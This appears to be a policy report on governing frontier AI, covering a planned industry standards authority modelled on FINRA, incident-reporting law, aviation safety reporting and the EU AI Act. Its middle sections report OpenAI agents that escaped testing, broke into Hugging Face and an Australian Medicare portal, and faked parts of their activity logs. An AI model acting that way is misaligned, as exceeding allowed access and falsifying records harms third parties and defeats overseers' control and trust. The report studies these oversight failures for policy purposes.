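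Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei published his essay on 12 September, as The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reported. Three days after the essay, OpenAI confirmed that the three companies were working on Hassabis's idea.

The companies first wanted a standards body with federal oversight. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). By 24 September, the companies intended to go ahead without the government. They had tentatively named the body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and were considering several well-known people for chief executive. They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

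The authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Certification could fill the gap in the accord that Desai identified, since the six signatories have promised to hire auditors without agreeing on who is qualified. But the signatories must choose their auditors by 31 December, possibly before the authority exists, and may then be reluctant to replace a firm that later fails certification.

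A focus on testing before release would also miss some of the danger. Mascellino notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all disclosed cases in which models got out of test environments or used them to reach other systems. A certificate for release comes too late to prevent an accident during testing. Britain's AI Security Institute similarly warned in October, in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), that risks were emerging earlier, while companies were still developing their models. The accord is broader than Hassabis's proposal on this point because its controls also apply during training.

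### How FINRA works

FINRA is a private non-profit organisation, but federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to join. A new firm needs FINRA's approval before it can open for business. FINRA writes rules of conduct, sends examiners to check that firms follow them, and pays for this largely with its members' fees.

FINRA can also impose heavy penalties. In 2021, it fined Robinhood, a share-trading app, $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million for failures that included misleading information and outages. It can suspend or expel a firm, and a firm that loses its membership generally cannot keep dealing with the public.

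The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for securities markets, supervises FINRA. Most new FINRA rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can also change existing rules and inspects FINRA's work. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. This supervision is a safeguard and may also be legally necessary. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court found that FINRA probably could not expel a firm through a fast-track procedure before the SEC could review the decision.

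The table compares FINRA with the two arrangements for AI.

| | FINRA | Standards authority, as planned in September | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must take part | Almost every firm that trades securities for the public | Nobody | Nobody |
| Rules | Binding rules, most of which need SEC approval | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors | Four layers of controls, with detailed standards to follow |
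| Who inspects | FINRA's own examiners | Outside auditors certified by the authority | Auditors hired by each company |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not settled | None |
| Public supervisor | SEC | None | None, though a task force meets the companies |

The AI companies have therefore copied FINRA's functions but not, so far, the features that make brokers obey it. They could reproduce some of these by contract, for example by having members agree to pay fines and to forfeit a deposit if they refuse to pay. But a company that disliked the penalties could refuse to join, or leave later, which a broker can't do without losing most of its business. Penalties that a private body imposes on competitors would also carry antitrust risks, which are greater without a public supervisor.

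FINRA and its predecessor regularly inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage without discovering his enormous fraud. FINRA says the fraud was in an investment-advice business outside its authority. The SEC had authority over that business and missed the fraud too. An AI standards body with strict rules and capable inspectors could likewise miss whatever its members kept outside its authority, such as models that a company uses only internally.

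### Members, penalties and the government's testers

It is unclear who would join the authority besides its three planners. Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have signed the accord, but it does not oblige them to accept another body's standards. If the standards delayed products, a developer that stayed out could release sooner than its rivals while still benefiting from their precautions.

Customers might provide some of the pressure that the law does not. Desai argues that executives choosing an AI supplier need to know who assessed it, which safeguards the assessors examined and what they left out. If banks and hospitals bought only from developers with certified auditors, developers would gain sales by taking part, and certification could become closer to mutually beneficial coordination. However, customers care most about risks to themselves. A bank has good reason to ask whether a model leaks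 its data, but less reason to pay extra for a model that is harder for a stranger to use to make a weapon.

The authority's work could also overlap with that of the US government, which already has a testing centre. The AI Security Institute apparently calls this centre by a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. A June 2026 executive order also set up a voluntary review in which developers can give national security agencies early access to the models most capable of cyberattacks. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reported that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

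Some overlap could be useful, since two independent teams may find different faults. But each might assume that the other had tested for a particular danger, just as each of the three levels of government in Louisiana left the buses to the others. One sensible division would be for the government centre to run the tests that depend on classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, and for the industry body to write the general standards and certify auditors. Somebody would still have to decide what happens when the two disagree about whether a model is safe.

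The number of standards is growing as well. The accord's signatories plan to write some, the new authority would write others, and the British institute is working on best practice with industry. The startup AIUC released a framework for AI safety audits in 2025, with input from several AI companies and more than 250 executives of large corporations. Developers will want a common standard so that they don't have to repeat the same audit. They may also want whichever standard is easiest to meet, so the one they agree on may not be strict.

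### Whose interests the standards would serve

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in a post of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write the rules and "whose interests the rules are protecting". The Straits Times dates the post to 13 September, before the companies gave up on federal oversight.

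Even well-intended standards can favour large companies, because much of the cost of complying does not depend on a company's size. Suppose audits, incident reports and a safety team cost $20 million a year. A developer with $20 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on compliance, while one with $100 million would spend 20%. Desai also warned that smaller firms might not be able to afford an expensive assurance process, and wanted expectations to match the risks.

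Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run it on their own computers. After that, they cannot see how people use the model, and they cannot withdraw it if it proves dangerous. A standard that required every developer to monitor its models after release would effectively ban publishing weights. Google and OpenAI have published smaller open-weight models, but all three planners earn their money mainly from models they keep closed, so they would lose little from such a ban and might gain customers.

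That commercial interest does not make the safety argument wrong. If a model could help someone build a biological weapon, it is dangerous that the developer cannot withdraw it after release. A standard based on a model's dangerous abilities would be easier to defend than one that treated all open-weight models alike. It would also spare most small developers, whose models are less capable.

The planners can reply that they asked for public oversight and the government turned it down. Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes". After the accord, Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. If the only choice in September was between a private body and none, even weak common standards might have been better than waiting for a law. The companies could start to fix some of the accord's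 gaps without Congress, such as the missing definition of an auditor.

The companies' request for federal oversight is weaker evidence of good intentions than it looks, because a government that backed their standards could also have imposed them on Cohere. A company that wanted to burden its rivals might have preferred that to a private body they could ignore. Without federal backing, the authority is less able both to protect the public and to exclude competitors. The cartel charge would become more serious if governments or large customers later required the authority's certificates.

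The government had its testing centre and states could pass their own laws, so it is also an exaggeration to say that no public alternative existed. Washington was unwilling to compel developers to take part, and a voluntary body cannot make up for that. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, rejected a regulator controlled by the White House and argued for independent standard-setting and auditing. By that test, a body controlled by the three leading developers would avoid political control but would still not be independent.

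FINRA's board structure is one way to limit the control Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would have over the authority. The board has more public members than industry members, and FINRA's rules reserve three seats for small firms, the same number as for large ones. The three companies could give smaller developers and the public similar representation when they set up the authority, without an executive order.

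## The Hugging Face and Medicare breaches and the duty to report incidents

The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would set rules for reporting safety incidents. Two breaches in the summer of 2026 showed how little the existing rules required. In each, AI agents that OpenAI was training or testing got into another organisation's computers. Several bodies shared responsibility for investigating the breaches and informing others, but none had to compile a full account.

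### Who knew about the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the model-hosting company, over five days in July. The table combines dates from Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), Fortune (2026) and Willison's blog post *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents going online without permission |
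| 27 June | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 9–13 July | The agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack, and OpenAI asks whether it is affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI starts investigating a break-in within its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learns that it already has, and realises that the two incidents are the same |
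| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |

Hugging Face did not know whose agents had attacked it when it announced the attack, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. It had already reported the intrusion to law enforcement and brought in outside forensic specialists, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). OpenAI's announcement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) credited its own security team with discovering the unusual activity. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, citing people familiar with the investigation, reported that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over and the FBI knew about it. Both accounts can be true, since OpenAI found the activity in its own network three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the attack.

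OpenAI's technical report in August conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". The company had two chances to act, in May and June, before anyone outside it was harmed. Both were near misses that no outsider knew about, so only OpenAI's staff could have treated them as a warning.

### Investigators who agreed not to ask

OpenAI chose the first outside investigators itself. It worked with the security company CrowdStrike and asked two research non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, to assess how the models had behaved. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that the researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. It also reported that they agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to investigate how well the company's safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed, or how effectively it had investigated and repaired the damage.

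The 18 days under investigation did not include the first warnings in May. They also ended on the last day of the attack, so they missed the following week, when OpenAI had not yet realised what its agents had done. METR and Redwood could therefore explain a good deal about the models but little about the company. They could have explained nothing without OpenAI's permission, which is the usual weakness of an investigation that needs its subject's consent.

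Public officials had powers the researchers lacked, but they used them late. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August, and other states asked it to preserve documents. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and sued the company on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the main allegations, which are that OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all of them and answered subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, and had notified the affected organisations. It also said the suit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had found.

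### The Medicare portal

The second breach happened before the first, but took much longer to come out. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the Australian government gave to parliament. Early on 19 June, an OpenAI agent with a research task about medical spending got into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare. It retrieved both public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

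After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI searched the records of billions of past agent runs for similar behaviour. Its security team had documented the Medicare incident by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. OpenAI first told someone in Australia 29 days later, at 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, when it emailed an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public.

Services Australia's staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily check of the inbox. They started testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a vulnerability. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute learned of the incident nine days after the email arrived. So OpenAI was responsible for 83 days of the roughly three-month delay, and the Australian government for the rest.

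On 24 September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). OpenAI apologised four days later in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). In October, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, also apologised to a parliamentary committee, according to White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach*.

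The prime minister's department (PM&C) reviewed the incident with several other agencies. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) lists Services Australia among them, which means the agency that had overlooked the email helped to judge the response to it. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* still criticised both OpenAI and the government. It called the timing and method of OpenAI's first disclosure "inadequate". It also found that the government had designed its procedures for malicious attacks. Officials were unsure whether an accident caused by a company's AI agent was something new, and did not consider the wider implications early enough.

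Albanese's government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations on 10 November. The third is only to "consider" requiring AI safety incidents to be reported within a fixed time, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that this creates no new duty. The government plans AI safety legislation in 2027, with a dedicated regulator and "significant penalties", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

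### What the law required

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires frontier developers to report some incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). The European Union's AI Act also requires incident reporting, and a voluntary code of practice adds deadlines that depend on the type of harm.

| | California | New York | European Union |
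|---|---|---|---|
| Duty in force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 |
| Who receives the report | The state's Office of Emergency Services | The state | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", with 2 to 15 days under the voluntary code |
| What companies must report | "Critical safety incidents", most of which involve actual injury or very large damage | The same definition | Serious incidents, such as those that cause death or serious harm to property |

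In August, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services told state legislators that the Hugging Face attack "did not meet the threshold". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain how a cyberattack by escaped AI agents could fall outside the definition of a reportable incident. Three of the definition's four categories require actual harm, from bodily injury at the low end to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, at the high end. The fourth requires a model to have used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

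Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met the first two parts of this category. The last part was the hardest to satisfy because the attack had injured nobody and done limited damage. They also noticed that the rule is backwards. A reporting law is supposed to start an investigation, but this one depends on the company already knowing whether a model was deceptive or what the behaviour implies about future catastrophes, which it often cannot tell until somebody has investigated.

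California's legislature chose this narrow scope. According to a California State Assembly analysis, amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm, and cut the largest fine from $10 million to $1 million. The Office of Emergency Services said the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. One argument for a narrow rule is that an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may miss an important one. But Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

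A lower threshold alone would not have revealed much more about the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI published its first account one day after it recognised the incident, well within every deadline in the table. California's law requires little more than a date and a short summary, and OpenAI had already volunteered more. The public lacked an account of the company's own decisions in May and June, and would not have got one under EU law either. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026) notes that the EU does not require an independent investigation or require developers to routinely share lessons with the rest of the industry.

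For the Medicare breach, the deadline mattered more. Australia had no dedicated AI safety law, so OpenAI did not miss a deadline under one. If Australia had applied California's 15-day limit from the day OpenAI documented the incident, the company would have reported it two weeks late.

### Why a company may stay silent

A company that reports an incident may lose customers, and the people it harmed may use the report in court. Rivals can also learn from the report about weaknesses in the company's safeguards and what its unreleased models can do. But the lessons that make future accidents less likely are useful to every developer.

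Suppose a report on a near miss costs a company 30, and the lesson is worth 10 to each of five companies, including the one that reports. The industry gains 20 overall, but the company that reports loses 20. If it stays silent, it loses 50 if someone finds out and nothing otherwise. The company does better by reporting only if the chance of exposure is above 40%.

Lawmakers could punish concealment more severely, but if the chance of exposure is only 10%, a company that is caught must lose more than 200 for silence to be the worse choice. They could also make exposure more likely by putting inspectors or embedded evaluators inside companies, or reduce the cost of reporting. If a report costs the company less than 10, it gains by reporting even if nobody would otherwise find out.

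The two breaches fit this reasoning, though two cases can't prove it. Hugging Face had already gone to the police and the public, so OpenAI had little to gain from silence, and it admitted its part within a day of recognising it. In Australia, apparently nobody had noticed the breach, and OpenAI took at least 29 days to report it by email. OpenAI's staff were also working through billions of records, which may explain some of the delay. The company did eventually report the breach, perhaps because investigators in the United States were already asking for its records.

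Voluntary reporting also disadvantages the company that does it. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI, for example, complained that California had singled it out, although California also accuses it of withholding information. Requiring every developer to report removes some of this disadvantage, because reporting no longer sets the honest company apart.

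### How aviation persuaded pilots to report

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood when it was safe to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the industry had no established way to pass the warning to other airlines.

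The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme the following year, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, the FAA therefore arranged for NASA, which has no power over pilots, to run the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot, controller or mechanic who sees something dangerous can send NASA a report. NASA's analysts may telephone for details. They then remove the names, return the identifying part of the form to the sender, and add the rest to a public database. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA and others who can deal with it. The FAA has promised not to use these reports to punish the people who send them, except for reports of accidents and crimes, which NASA passes on to the authorities.

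Reporting also brings limited immunity. If the FAA learns from another source that a pilot broke a rule, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the licence if four conditions hold:

- the pilot sent NASA a report within ten days
- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.

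A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It works out the probable cause and recommends improvements, which the FAA may reject. The board can't fine anyone or change the rules. Under federal law, nobody can use its conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, though the underlying facts are available to everyone.

### Evidence that it works

There is good evidence that protecting people who report incidents produces more reports. NASA receives roughly 100,000 a year. In 2001, Denmark changed its law to give air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity when they reported their own errors. Its air traffic control service received about 15 reports in the year before the change and more than 900 in the year after. The same law made reporting compulsory and allowed fines for staying silent, so immunity may not explain the whole increase.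 The combination worked, and a country could copy it for AI.

It is harder to establish whether more reports mean fewer crashes. A joint team of American officials and airlines calculated that the risk of dying on a US commercial flight fell by 83% between 1998 and 2008. The team used safety data that airlines shared voluntarily, but aircraft, training and navigation also improved over those years. After the 1974 crash, the FAA also ordered airlines to install devices that warn pilots when they are too close to the ground, and the effect of those devices is hard to separate from the effect of reporting. The number of reports also depends on how willing people are to write them, so it doesn't reliably show how many dangerous events occurred.

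Such a system could be less effective for AI companies than for pilots. A pilot's mistake usually endangers the pilot as well as the passengers, whereas an AI developer's mistake may harm people it has never dealt with. There are also hundreds of thousands of pilots, so a report without a name reveals little about its author. With only a handful of frontier developers, readers could probably guess which company's agents had attacked a model-hosting service. A confidential AI system would therefore have to hold back more detail than NASA does, and other developers need those details. It might work better for individual employees, such as the on-call staff who saw the alert in June, than for whole companies.

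### GovAI's seven recommendations

In a policy brief published on 18 September, Zaheed Kara of GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, proposed changes to the American state laws and the EU's rules. GovAI recommends:

1. extending compulsory reporting to near misses
2. covering incidents that models cause during training, testing and use inside the company
3. making an independent investigation compulsory when an incident or near miss is serious enough
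4. insisting on better ways to trace an AI agent to whoever is running it
5. specifying which data developers must keep
6. testing safe harbours, which are legal promises not to punish stated conduct, to encourage early and frank reports
7. making developers plan how to fix failures, checking that they do so, and sharing the lessons across the industry.

Most of these respond to something that went wrong that summer. The first two might have required OpenAI to report what its staff saw in May, six weeks before the attack. The third would have replaced the terms that METR and Redwood negotiated with OpenAI. With better tracing, Hugging Face might have known on 16 July whom to call. Record-keeping matters because, according to METR's report, the agents had faked parts of their activity logs.

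Including near misses is the most valuable of these changes and the hardest to define. Wei and Heim, in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, define incidents as events that did or could have caused harm. OpenAI searched billions of runs, and if one in a million of a company's two billion runs could have caused harm, it would have 2,000 incidents to report. Arnold and Llerena suggest that developers report less urgent events periodically, and that laws allow them to combine and anonymise these reports. For serious events, a company could send a short notice first and the details once it has dealt with the emergency. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty on what the government could learn from a report, for example because a model did something unexpected or a safety measure failed, so developers would not have to decide whether a model had been "deceptive".

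A report is also useless if the office that receives it can't act on it. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws limit what state agencies may share about companies' internal use of their models, even though the federal government would take the lead if such a model threatened national security. California's office publishes only an anonymised summary once a year, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. If the rule had covered the warnings of May 2026, other developers might not have read about them until 2027.

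### Singapore's proposal for an international pilot

National rules might not have helped Services Australia, since the company with the information was in another country. At an online meeting of the European Commission and 22 countries on 28 October, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for reporting AI incidents. He compared it to aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. Under the plan described in AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026), interested countries would first agree on common categories of incident and what information to share, then find a secure way to collect and exchange it. They would learn what works before considering anything larger.

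Wong also wanted to hear from the governments and businesses that use frontier models. Most knowledge about the models' safety comes from their developers, he said, but users encounter serious failures too. These failures may not meet any existing threshold for reporting. A hospital that discovers a fault in a model has less reason to hide it than the developer does, so asking users is an easy way to get information that developers might withhold.

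Agreeing on categories should be fairly easy, because a common format benefits every country that adopts it, but persuading countries to fill in the reports will be harder. A government may not want to admit that an AI agent got into its health system, or to embarrass a company whose investment it hopes to attract. The pilot also cannot require developers to report to the participating governments, so its best information about events inside laboratories will come from countries with their own rules that require developers to report.

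### Do safe harbours let companies off?

The main objection to protecting companies that report incidents is that it gives them less reason to be careful. Suppose a precaution costs 4 and lowers the chance of an incident by 20 percentage points, and an incident leads to fines and damages of 30. The precaution saves the company an expected 6, which is more than it costs. If a company that reports the incident pays only 5, the precaution saves an expected 1, and the company does better to skip it and file a good report if an incident happens.

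Bonta's lawsuit illustrates the objection, since part of his case rests on OpenAI's own statement that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times. Under a broad safe harbour, the company might have made the same statement and faced no legal action. The Australian review wanted "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct" as well as cooperation, and a government that gave up those consequences to get cooperation would find it hard to justify that to the people affected.

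Aviation's rules show how to narrow the protection. The FAA's waiver does not cover accidents or prevent injured passengers from suing. A similar rule for AI would have protected a report about the agents that went online in May, when reporting them could still have prevented the attack, but would have left OpenAI liable for what happened to Hugging Face in July. Excluding deliberate violations would matter too, since a company that has ignored several alerts would struggle to call the next incident inadvertent. Somebody would have to decide which violations count as deliberate, and the company's lawyers would dispute that decision.

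The limit on repeat offenders would need changing. A pilot can reasonably go five years without a second violation, but a developer that runs millions of tests would lose its protection almost at once. A better condition might be that the company has fixed the fault it last reported, which is why GovAI's seventh recommendation is needed alongside its sixth.

A safe harbour could also protect only the report. Prosecutors would be unable to use it as evidence, but could still build a case against the company from logs, witnesses and material from the victim. This preserves more accountability than full immunity but gives companies less reason to come forward, because prosecutors could learn from a report where to look. Legislators have to choose how much accountability to trade for more reporting. Making the protection temporary at first would let them see whether companies report more before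 they make it permanent. A short reporting deadline would help with either kind of protection. Under the ten-day limit that applies to aircraft pilots, OpenAI's email to Services Australia would have arrived too late to qualify.

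## The EU AI Act and the division of responsibility

In most of the cases discussed so far, companies and agencies had to work out for themselves who should act. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, assigns duties in advance to each company that builds, adapts or uses an AI system. It is a test of whether law can solve the problem of many hands.

Suppose a company builds a general-purpose model, a software firm adapts it into a tool that ranks job applications, and an employer buys the tool. The tool gives a well-qualified applicant a low score because she spent three years caring for a parent, and the employer rejects her without anyone reading her application.

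Any of the three could have caused the mistake. The model may have learned from its training data to associate career breaks with poor work. The software firm may have tested the tool only on people without such breaks. The employer's staff may have accepted every score without question.

### What each company must do

The Act distinguishes providers, which develop a model or system and market it under their own name, from deployers, which use a system in their work. The model company is the model's provider, the software firm is the tool's provider, and the employer is a deployer. The tool counts as high-risk because it falls under Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Article 26 deployer obligations* gives CV screening, credit scoring and university admissions as examples of these uses.

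| | Main duties | Information to pass on | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | Document how it trained and tested the model | What the model can and can't do, for firms that build on it | August 2025 |
| Software firm | Manage risks, use suitable data, make human oversight possible, certify the tool | Instructions for use, for the employer | December 2027 |
| Employer | Follow the instructions, supervise the tool, keep its logs for at least six months | Notice to applicants, and warnings to the software firm and the authorities | December 2027 |

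Mishcon de Reya's *Article 53 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* reproduces the model company's duties, which include giving its technical documentation to the authorities if they ask. The European Commission justifies these rules by pointing out that firms further down the chain cannot meet their own obligations unless they understand the model they are building on.

The software firm has the longest list of obligations. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* puts first the duty to make sure that the tool meets all the requirements for high-risk systems. For a recruitment tool, the firm certifies this itself, and no outside check is required. Members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme also assessed themselves at first, and their emissions fell no faster than those of other companies.

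The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to put people with enough competence, training and authority in charge of overseeing the tool. If the employer has reason to think the tool is dangerous even when used as instructed, the employer must stop using it and alert the software firm and the authorities. The applicant has the right to ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the tool's role in the decision, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. How well the employer can answer depends on what the software firm and the model company have told it.

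Employers also have to send information back to the software firm. Suppose the tool rejects 30% of applicants with career breaks and 20% of everyone else. An employer with ten applicants who have had career breaks would reject about three of them instead of two, which could easily be chance. If the software firm has 500 such customers, the tool has rejected about 1,500 of 5,000 applicants with breaks instead of 1,000, a difference far too large to be chance. Only the software firm can see this pattern, and only if it has its customers' results. According to A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, discrimination by a recruitment tool has to be reported only if it happens on a large scale, so somebody must notice the pattern before anyone has to report it.

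Most of these rules do not apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them a week before that date. Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as toys. The Commission had wanted the duties to start once technical standards and guidance were ready, as CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) recounts, but legislators chose fixed dates. Fixed dates let companies plan, but the standards may not be ready in time. Until December 2027, job applicants will have to rely mainly on data protection and discrimination law.

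### When a company that adapts AI becomes its provider

The European Commission's *Article 25* lists three ways in which a company takes on a provider's duties for a high-risk system that someone else made:

- it puts its own name or trademark on the system
- it makes a substantial modification to the system
- it changes the purpose of an ordinary system in a way that makes it high-risk.

An employer could change a system's purpose without writing code, by telling a general office chatbot to rank job applications. The employer would then have all the software firm's duties in the example. The chatbot's maker would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to give the employer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

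The maker's duty to help does not apply if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be turned into a high-risk one. A chatbot company can therefore avoid the duty by adding one line to its terms of service. An employer that turns the chatbot into a high-risk system anyway will have a provider's duties without the information it needs to carry them out. The line may deter employers who read the terms, but it does not protect people who apply for jobs with employers who do not read them.

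A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in its original assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. This definition is hard to apply to software that changes every few weeks. In June 2026, CERRE reported that the Commission was still writing its guidelines on substantial modification.

The Act has no rule for companies that modify a general-purpose model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Under Commission guidelines, a company that adapts a model becomes the provider of a new one if the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Adapting a model for recruitment takes a tiny fraction of that, so the model company remains responsible for the model and the software firm only for the tool. The test is simple, but computing power is a poor measure of danger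 because someone with access to a model's weights can remove its safeguards with very little of it.

### Who supervises whom

Only the Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models. National market surveillance authorities, which check products after they go on sale, supervise most AI systems. The Digital Omnibus moved supervision of some systems to the AI Office, and the Future of Life Institute's *Article 75* gives the amended rules. The table shows how they apply to recruitment.

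| Under supervision | Supervisor |
|---|---|
| The general-purpose model | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool made by a separate software firm | National authority |
| A recruitment tool made by the model company or its corporate group | AI Office |
| A recruitment tool built into a very large online platform, such as LinkedIn | AI Office |
| An employer that uses any of these tools | National authority, unless the employer or its group also made the tool |

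The applicant's case would therefore start with a national authority. If the fault turned out to be in the model, only the AI Office could act against the model company. Under *Article 88* of the Act, the national authority can ask the Commission to use its powers over the model when the authority needs this to do its own work.

If the AI Office is responsible for the tool itself, a national authority that suspects a breach can send it a reasoned request through its country's official contact point. The AI Office must say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why. Four months is a long time for someone looking for work, but the deadline at least stops each authority from assuming indefinitely that the other is handling the matter.

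The AI Office also depends on national authorities. *Article 75a* (Future of Life Institute) lets the Office's officials enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records and question staff when they investigate the systems the Office supervises. If a company obstructs them, the national authority must help, with the police if necessary.

This arrangement requires every country to have an authority in place, but many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline to name theirs. A country without a contact point has no proper way to send the AI Office a request. A country that met the deadline may still have several authorities, because a separate body may check systems used by banks or the police (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026).

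The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, request access to models, test them and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. But the unit that does this work had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. They went to more than 30 companies, so the unit had roughly one person per company.

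The Act allows the Commission to ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but the penalty for refusing is a fine. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer who sits on Ireland's AI advisory council, told MLex (2026) that the AI Office cannot keep a model off the European market and that fines are the most it can impose. This is slightly too strong, because the Commission can still ask for a model to be restricted or withdrawn.

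### Joint and several liability

A fine does not compensate the person who was harmed. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to new products from 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, they are jointly and severally liable, which means the victim can claim the whole amount from any one of them. The company that pays can then try to recover the others' shares.

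The directive will not help the rejected applicant. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or lost wages by themselves. Suppose instead that another firm adapts the same model into an app that advises patients on their medicines, and a patient takes a dangerous dose. The damage comes to €900,000. A court finds that both the model and the app were defective and that the model company should bear a third of the damages.

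If each company were liable only for its own share, the model company would pay €300,000. The patient would have to get the other €600,000 from the app firm, and would lose that money if the firm had gone bankrupt. Under joint and several liability, the model company has to pay the full €900,000 and bears the loss if the app firm cannot repay its €600,000 share.

This gives the model company a reason to look at who uses its model. Suppose the chance of such an accident is 1% and half of all app firms could not pay anything.

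| | Each pays only its share | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Model company's expected cost | 1% × €300,000 = €3,000 | 1% × (€300,000 + half of €600,000) = €6,000 |
| Saving from a check that halves the risk | €1,500 | €3,000 |

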